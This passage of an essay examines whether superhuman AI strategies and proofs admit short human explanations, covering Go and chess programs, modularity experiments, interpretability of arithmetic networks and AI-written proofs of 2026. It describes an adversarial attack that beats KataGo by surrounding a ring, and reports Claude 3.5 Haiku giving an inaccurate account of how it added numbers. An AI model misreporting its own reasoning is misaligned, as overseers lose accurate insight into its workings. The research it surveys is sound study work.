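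Some lessons failed, including one about gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black could bring out a rook to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

In another puzzle, AlphaZero activated its queen instead of exchanging it, even though Black could attack White's king. The grandmaster said they would have been really worried, but AlphaZero had calculated a tactical defence that came two moves later. A person who learns the idea behind such a move may still be unable to do the calculation that makes it safe, so a more cautious move may be better for them.

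There is little sign so far that the new programs have improved elite chess as a whole. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the best engines' recommendations. The quality of the decisions rose fairly steadily over four decades, and programs with neural networks had no significant effect on the best players. But the data stop in 2021, only about three years after an open-source version of AlphaZero's method appeared. Carlsen's remark is compatible with this result, because a player can change style without making better moves.

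### Go after move 37

The effect on Go is much clearer. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On move 37 of the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth.

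In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), AlphaGo developer David Silver recalls that some players thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake by the operator. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Silver says players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. So almost nobody could have predicted the move, but people learned to use the idea fairly quickly.

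AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. During its 40 days of training, it discovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over many centuries, then abandoned some of them in favour of its own. As with the threats formula in chess, the program's play first came to resemble human knowledge and then partly moved away from it. In this case, professionals have since adopted several of the new patterns.

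Researchers can measure how human play has changed by using a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move gives a 60 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 57 per cent, the player has lost three percentage points. Bilalić and colleagues summarise a study by Choi and others, which found that the quality of human moves stayed roughly level until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

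Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and also found that play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Moves not seen in earlier recorded games became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions. In another study, Shin's group found that professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. That makes the programs a likely cause, though military service may also have left less time for practice.

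But much of this improvement could be copying. Someone who memorises a program's corner pattern will score well as long as the opponent plays the expected replies, even if they don't understand why it works. New moves don't rule this out, because a move can be new to human games and still come from a program the player studied. The measure also favours imitation, since the program's evaluations are its standard. If players copied a program's mistake, a similar program might record it as progress.

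A better test of understanding is to give players unfamiliar positions and ask for their reasons, as the chess study did. For Go players, the test could start from a memorised pattern and introduce a bad reply that doesn't appear in any program's recommended lines. A player who understands the pattern should be able to punish the mistake, but one who has only memorised it will often miss the chance.

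### Simple plans that beat superhuman Go programs

After losing to an improved AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that beat him wasn't close to perfect, since AlphaGo Zero defeated it 89–11 a few months later. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185 and says that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual rating formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

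A Go program's rating describes its results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available superhuman program. Human amateurs can easily beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking program's most effective plan against KataGo is easy to describe. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all the stones in it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the plan and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

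These programs turn winning positions into losing ones, which a perfect player would never do, and an amateur can exploit this again and again. They are therefore well short of the limit p.b. was talking about.

The ring is also a good example for King's side of the argument. It looks like bad Go to an expert, and it would be bad against a competent human, but it beats a program that no human can beat by playing normally. Anyone who knows the rules can follow the explanation. People needed a machine to find this weakness, but then one person could exploit it unaided. The plan is simple because it relies on a particular flaw in the opponent, so it doesn't suggest that the best strategy for Go in general is simple.

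Tom Tseng and colleagues later tried to remove the flaw by training Go programs on positions built to illustrate the attack, by repeatedly training them against new attackers, and by using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks again involved capturing a ring of stones.

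## Whether optimisation produces separable parts

People who train a Go program usually reward it only for winning. If its strategy still came out in separate parts, a judge could hope to study strong strategies piece by piece, even though nobody had rewarded the program for having parts. Simon's parable of the watchmakers gives one reason to expect parts, but researchers can also test the idea directly by using a search to improve a small system and then examining its structure.

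### Circuits that evolved under changing goals

Living things contain many modules, which are clusters of components that connect mostly to each other. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity*, which draws on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, mentions that biologists can swap the sensors in a bacterium so that it follows a different chemical. But simulated evolution, the method used to develop many of the trained prisoner's dilemma strategies, usually produces tangled systems without clear modules.

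In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Alon looked for the cause of this difference by evolving logic circuits, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Circuits that had to compute one fixed function were highly non-modular. Circuits developed modules when the goal changed every 20 generations, as long as each new goal reused most of the old one's pieces. For example, the goal might alternate between "exactly one of A and B is on, *and* exactly one of C and D is on" and the same condition with *or* joining the two halves. A circuit with a separate part for each pair then has to change only the piece that combines them. Circuits evolved under changing goals also reached a given performance much faster than those with a fixed goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of the effect simple enough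 to solve mathematically.

The post applies the same idea to animals. A new habitat may change an animal's food without changing the air, so it helps if the gut can change without changing the lungs. The ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, has always had nearly the same job, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Chess also has a fixed goal. Its positions vary, but varying the inputs in the fixed-goal experiment wasn't enough to produce modules.

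Changing goals don't always produce separable parts, either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose target kept alternating. Modularity didn't rise under any setting the researchers tried, even when only half of the target genes alternated.

### A price on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular networks without changing the goal. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether a pattern of interest appeared on both the left and the right half. In one condition, selection depended on the share of the 256 possible images that a network judged correctly. In the other, selection also favoured shorter connections, but connection length counted only a quarter of the time. They ran each condition 50 times for 25,000 generations.

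Researchers can measure modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of a network's connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. A network made of two equal, unconnected halves scores 0.5, because all of its connections fall inside the halves and only half would be expected to by chance.

| Median result, or share of trials | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
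| --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both" changed to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt when "either" changed to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows cover only networks that had already reached a perfect score on their first task. Clune and colleagues also tested changing goals, which produced at most about as much modularity as the connection cost did. Combining the two produced more. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a connection cost also led to modules within modules. Without that cost, no such hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical.

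To see why performance alone wasn't enough, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, some modular and others tangled. On this task, selecting only for correct answers therefore gives no reason to expect one kind rather than the other. That counts against p.b.'s expectation that superior play will tend to be elegant, but it doesn't support Putera's expectation of an overwhelming web.

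The tidy networks did reach a perfect score more often in the time available. But this advantage, like that of Hora's half-built watches, helps a maker with limited resources. A search with unlimited time could find a perfect network of either kind. The experiment also used only tiny networks, with at most 23 nodes each.

The parts of a network with a high Q may not mean anything to a person. Clune and colleagues also set a task that doesn't divide into parts, which was to detect whether any four pixels were black. Penalising connections raised Q there too, although less than on the task with two halves. This penalty favours sparse networks, which people will find easier to follow only if the clusters correspond to something in the problem.

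### A network that adds by going round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined one small trained network in great detail. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

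The model soon got all the pairs it was trained on right and nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. Nanda and colleagues found that by then it was treating addition as rotation, as people do when they use a clock to work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

The network places each number on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, every step of 1 covers k/113 of a full turn. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stores a number's place on a circle as a cosine and a sine, and it can combine two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

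cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is 2πk/113. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = sum over the five frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and picks the answer with the highest score.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or one full turn plus 38.2. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score of 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "circle-wrapping trick", since wrapping around the circle takes care of the subtraction automatically.

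One circle isn't enough, because 25 sits only about 3 degrees from 17 on it and scores almost as well. The other circles separate them:

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others but works on the same principle. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Most of the network's neurons, the units that each compute one number, also dealt with a single frequency.

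Here a search for performance produced a short idea with separate parts, although nobody had built circles into the network. But the training also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking every connection in the network, and without a pressure of this sort the network didn't make its late switch from memorising to the general method. As in Clune's experiment, the result seems to be due in large part to a penalty added to the goal of performing well.

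### One algorithm or several

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that similar networks can learn different methods, which counts against the idea that strategies converge on the best ideas. Some networks used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which finds the point midway between the two numbers and works inside the circle.

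An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 8 and 5 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from half past twelve to half past six. Pairs that add up to 2 o'clock have their midpoints on a different line, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. A network can solve this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. One Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, and 91.4 per cent of the time with three.

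Small changes in a network's design determined which method it seemed to use, and many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly stored the numbers in circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent among networks with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have used rough circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

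Two years later, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Clock and the Pizza have much more in common than they had seemed to. The researchers analysed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had released. They grouped neurons by frequency, rather than studying them one at a time, and looked at the shape that each group's activity traced out over every possible pair of inputs. In both networks the shape was a flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They trained hundreds more networks and again found the two designs nearly indistinguishable. In their view, the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

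A simpler design, which takes the two numbers side by side, produced the surface of a doughnut instead. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put both shapes in the same family.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks share as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 are enough to identify any whole number below 105. The networks' circles give less precise information, but they narrow down the answer in the same way, as frequency 35 rules out 25 in the table above.

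This is about the best evidence for convergence on a short, decomposable method. But the problem has a very tidy mathematical structure, rather like Nim, and the argument for a shared shape depends on how a network stores its numbers. That argument may not cover the networks without circles that Zhong and colleagues found.

### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its method is messier. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several models rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raises the scores of numbers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because many of these neurons raise its score at once.

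Even single neurons do not always fit their labels. Nikankin and colleagues labelled one neuron as favouring answers between 4 and 6 and answers that match the pattern 005. The ten numbers it favours include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891, which fit neither label.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a neater account. They found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, like a spiral staircase, where height reflects a number's size and position around each turn reflects features such as its last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, much as the Clock does.

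*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traces the parallel pathways that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum roughly, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have been misled about the method, although the answer was right.

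In each of these accounts, the model combines several partial clues at the same time instead of carrying digits from right to left. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, like counting around a clock with ten hours, so a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be a small part of a circular representation. The heuristics and the helix may be descriptions of the same mechanism at different scales, though nobody has shown that they fit together completely.

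Arithmetic in these models therefore has parts, and a person can understand many of them separately. It's much harder to see why so many rough clues give the right answer across thousands of sums. This is because the explanation is long, not because the parts are hard to separate, and it fits fairly well with the earlier idea that a robust strategy could be a large collection of simple plans.

### Shared concepts and tangled insides

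Arithmetic has known rules, whereas most strategies depend on concepts such as "ally" or "infection". John Wentworth, who doubted that people can divide up most problems, is more hopeful about concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world will lead many different learners to the same summaries. For example, to predict how a tank of gas will affect things outside it, you need its temperature and pressure but almost nothing about individual molecules. Any learner making such predictions has a reason to track temperature.

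In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as trained networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by measuring how much two networks agreed on which items were close neighbours. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

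*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, published by Rishi Jha and colleagues in 2025, reported a stronger result. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. Jha and colleagues learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing both models' embeddings of the same text. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. But all the models had learned from human writing, so any human concepts they share may come from that writing.

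In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into good performance. They suggest that standard training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, the information behind a single concept is scattered in separate pieces. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

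Their main example compares networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some evolved on a website where visitors chose images they liked and bred new ones from them, with no fixed target. Others learned to copy the finished image through standard training. Changing a single connection in an evolved network could alter the image sensibly, for example by opening the skull's mouth, while similar changes in a trained network mostly distorted it. This resembles Kashtan and Alon's result, since the visitors' goals kept changing while the training goal stayed fixed. The comparison is weak evidence about large models, however, because a network that copies one picture never has to use its concepts for anything else.

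Nobody could have detected the difference from the pictures alone. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as two representations that are equivalent under observation but differ when someone intervenes. The tests of convergence leave the same gap because they measure which things a network treats as alike. Two networks could match on that measure while computing it in very different ways, so networks can share concepts and still have tangled internal structure.

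### Olah's forecast of alien concepts

Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying what happens inside neural networks, expects the answer to change as systems get stronger. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described Olah's view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger said the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "pretty accurate".

On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Slightly more powerful ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions instead. Stronger models can express the real concepts, which makes them easier to understand again. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human level, after which models would start using what Hubinger calls "still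 crisp but now quite alien concepts".

That places Olah between p.b. and Putera. The strategies would still have clean parts, but people would have to learn new chunks to understand them. Olah guessed, when asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, that it has abstractions human players lack, and he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He expected more alien abstractions to take more effort. He also thought that translating a whole network into readable code might produce a program as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. No one person could hold that much code in mind, but programmers manage it by dividing it up.

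The evidence for the curve was thin in 2019, as the researcher Daniel Filan noted in a review of the post. He argued that nobody could be confident that image classifiers use human concepts, even if they seem to, without knowing how the networks construct those concepts. He added that, as far as he knew, people had learned new things about Go only by watching Go programs play, not by looking inside them. Later work on AlphaZero's concepts partly answers his doubts for chess. AlphaZero's measure of threats drifted from the human formula, which also fits Olah's curve, but one measure in one program can't establish the curve's shape.

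### Parts that nobody has found

Filan also objected that a network can use concepts that are easy to understand and still be very hard to read, which is a problem for all of this research. People have such concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring of the brain. When researchers find no separable parts in a network, the network may have none, or their tools may be too weak to detect them. The disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found was already in the Clock network, but it became visible only when they looked at whole groups of neurons.

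Clean findings also cover less than they may seem to. The Anthropic researchers who traced the sum 36 + 59 reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published successes are therefore likely to be the tidier cases, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a model's behaviour has a tidy explanation.

Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, replied to the same post with a working standard that counts an account of a network as faithful if it could replace the network without any loss of accuracy. The formula for addition modulo 113 meets this standard, since using it instead of the network's own scores reduced the error on unseen pairs. But the formula describes only the final scores, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still disputed the account of the steps in between. The formula is enough to predict the network's answers, but predicting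 what will happen when somebody retrains or alters the network also requires a correct account of those steps.

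## Machine-made proofs, designs and exploits

Besides playing games, computers have produced proofs, circuits and physics experiments that nobody had thought of. The evidence comes from separate case reports, so it doesn't show how often a strong solution has a short explanation. But people have tried to understand many of these results, in some cases for decades, with widely varying success.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

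A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

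Anyone can prove the first half by listing 7,824 colours, which a computer can check almost instantly. The second half requires ruling out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The program could rule out many at once because the colours of some numbers force the colours of others. If 3 and 4 are both red, for example, 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is blue too, 13 has to be red. The program looked for numbers whose colours would force many others, used them to split the problem into a million cases, and found a contradiction in each one. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, though it can be reconstructed from a 68-gigabyte file.

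*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a program that researchers had proved correct. The program needed a more detailed version of the proof, which filled 389 terabytes, or an average of 389 megabytes for each of the million cases. The check took 2,608 days of processor time but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The argument can therefore be broken into steps, any one of which a person could check, but there are far too many for a person to check them all.

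Ten years later, people understand the question and the method, but nobody has explained why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at another number. There may be no reason apart from the calculation. But Graham asked only whether the colouring eventually fails, and there could still be a short proof that it does.

### One line of logic

A proof can be much smaller than this and still resist explanation. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, found that a single equation is enough to generate all the laws of basic logic:

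((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

The dot means "not both", so x · y is false if x and y are both true, and true otherwise. The equation is easy to check. Suppose c is false. Then (a · b) · c is true, because its two sides aren't both true. For the same reason a · c is true, which makes (a · c) · a the opposite of a. Since a and its opposite can't both be true, the right-hand part is also true. Joining two true parts with the dot gives false, which matches c. The case where c is true is similar.

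Deriving every other law from this equation alone is difficult. Even the fact that a · b equals b · a takes a computer-generated proof with roughly a hundred intermediate results. In a 2025 essay, *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram described trying to make the proof something a person could follow. He looked for shorter versions and for familiar results along the way, and he tried language models, but he didn't find a way to explain it. After 25 years, people have verified the proof but still don't understand it. Few people besides Wolfram have had much reason to try, though, because the laws are already familiar and easy to justify in other ways.

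### Constructions that people improved

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to rewrite computer programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best ones. One of its best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method, however, uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

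You can confirm that the new method works by multiplying out its formulas. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found an equivalent version without complex numbers, which made the method more useful but didn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

In a problem about sums and differences, a person went further, replacing a large machine-made set with one that scored better and had a shorter description. Mathematicians want sets with few sums and many differences. The set 0, 1 and 3, for example, gives six different sums and seven different differences when you add or subtract any two members, including the same one twice. AlphaEvolve broke the record with a set of 54,265 numbers, and within weeks Robert Gerbicz beat it with a set far too large to list, which he described by a rule.

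Later in 2025 Terence Tao and three colleagues reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including some where it found nothing new. One of its constructions led Tao to a theorem about sets of points in finite geometries. He wrote the final proof himself and said the program's output had inspired the initial ideas. So people had to work to understand the construction before they could extend it to cases the program hadn't tried.

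### The long proofs of 2026

AlphaEvolve mostly searches for objects that a program can score. By early 2026, language models were also writing full proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge in which models had a week to answer ten research questions chosen to be absent from their training data. The models solved over half.

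The easiest result for people to absorb came in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n, or more precisely that it is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. According to *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the original proof didn't give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. A mathematician from another field found the explanatory remarks published with the proof "quite digestible". Another expert, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, credited AI with "original ingenious ideas".

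The later proofs were longer, and people have had more trouble with them:

| Result | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science, August | nearly 250 pages in all |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | 166 pages |
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function, October | 199 pages |
| Equations with fractional solutions, October | 62 pages, plus two other new papers it depends on |
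| Yang–Mills theory, late October | 1,147 pages, unpublished |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the September proof concerns whether the equations can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who works with AI, said the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting.

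On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related problems, under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, and claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases in another 27 per cent. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's Pro setting. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

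Many readers found the papers hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions researchers who found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that others had already proved.

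### New combinations of known ideas

An expert might fail to follow a proof because it uses alien concepts, is badly written, or draws on a field they don't know. The accounts from 2026 suggest that the last two causes matter a great deal.

Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, could see where one of the August proofs came from. The problem involves two players who share entangled particles, can't communicate, and have to win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. With n = 100 copies, for example, a chance of 1/n would be 1 per cent, while a chance of 0.9ⁿ would be about 0.003 per cent.

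The new proof establishes the faster rate. Yuen expected to need some time to digest it. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it starts where his own paper left off and gets past the limits of his approach, and that specialists in two other fields probably know the techniques it uses to do this "in some collective fashion". If he is right, people already have the chunks needed to understand the proof, but perhaps no one person has all of them.

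Scientific American also reported that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That was unfair to the people who had the ideas, and it made the proofs harder to understand, because a reader who doesn't know where an argument comes from can't look up a clearer account of it.

The October paper on the Riemann zeta function is another mixture of old and new. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The usual estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that is 10¹⁴, whereas the hypothesis would give roughly 10⁸.

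According to Leech and colleagues, this proof uses a new sieve (a method of counting primes by elimination) and combines two existing methods of comparison. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. Mathematicians had therefore misjudged which theorems were within reach, even though many of the techniques were familiar. Somebody wrote a follow-up paper within days.

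However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable, and that it didn't come from the standard procedure behind most of the release. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in later releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If rewriting makes most of the papers clear, that will show their results had short explanations all along.

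In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in these papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. He wrote this only three days after the release, so it is a prediction.

### What a computer check leaves open

People can accept a proof long before they understand it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". The definition doesn't require a human reader, so a computer can apply it to a proof of any length. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

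About 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, which is some evidence that the checks are worth having.

But the computer checks only the statement it receives, so somebody still has to make sure that this is the intended one. Suppose a programmer working on Graham's problem accidentally included zero among the numbers. Since 0² + 5² = 5², the program would treat 0, 5 and 5 as a triple, so 5 would need a different colour from 0. The same would be true of every other number. Then 3, 4 and 5 would all have the same colour, which the problem forbids, and a computer would certify a three-line proof that no colouring exists. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't answer Graham's question. *Efficient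 Certified Resolution Proof Checking* therefore makes its result conditional on a correct translation of the problem into logic.

This risk is small for the zeta result. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function that many people have already examined. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

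Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the argument in the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have come up with two different proofs. A mathematician who struggled through the paper to learn why the certified theorem is true may therefore have been reading a different argument, which no computer had checked.

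People can't yet rely on either kind of assurance for the unpublished Yang–Mills proof, which concerns whether a theory that underlies particle physics is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the five physicists deciding what to do with it have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

### Shortening a proof after the fact

Once a proof has been certified, people can work on simplifying it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an opaque proof may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand. He proposes measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and known theorems. A proof is shorter when it can name an idea from the library instead of spelling it out, much as the short proof of Boolos's inference depends on a concept that first-order logic lacks.

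In the 1980s, Letovsky worked on the same problem for computer programs. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with its name, which made the program shorter. It could also rearrange the code to reveal hidden patterns. The same approach could remove repetition from proofs. If a four-page argument appeared ten times in a 100-page proof, stating it once and referring back to it would cut the proof to about 64 pages.

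This may work well for papers that machines have padded or badly organised, but a library entry saves effort only for a reader who has learned it. The proof that Yuen described may be short given everything mathematicians have published, yet long given what any one of them knows. Wolfram's proof also shows that making a proof compact may not be enough, because its intermediate results have little use elsewhere and naming them wouldn't make them familiar.

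### Circuits and radio chips

Engineers usually build devices from parts with separate jobs, but a search program doesn't have to. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported an experiment with a chip whose wiring a computer can rewrite. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. An engineer would normally include a clock to time each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and only 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 billionths of a second per cycle.

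The program tested 50 candidate designs on the chip, bred new ones from the best, and repeated this for several thousand generations. The final circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly. More than half of its cells were unnecessary. A few others had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They must have influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect.

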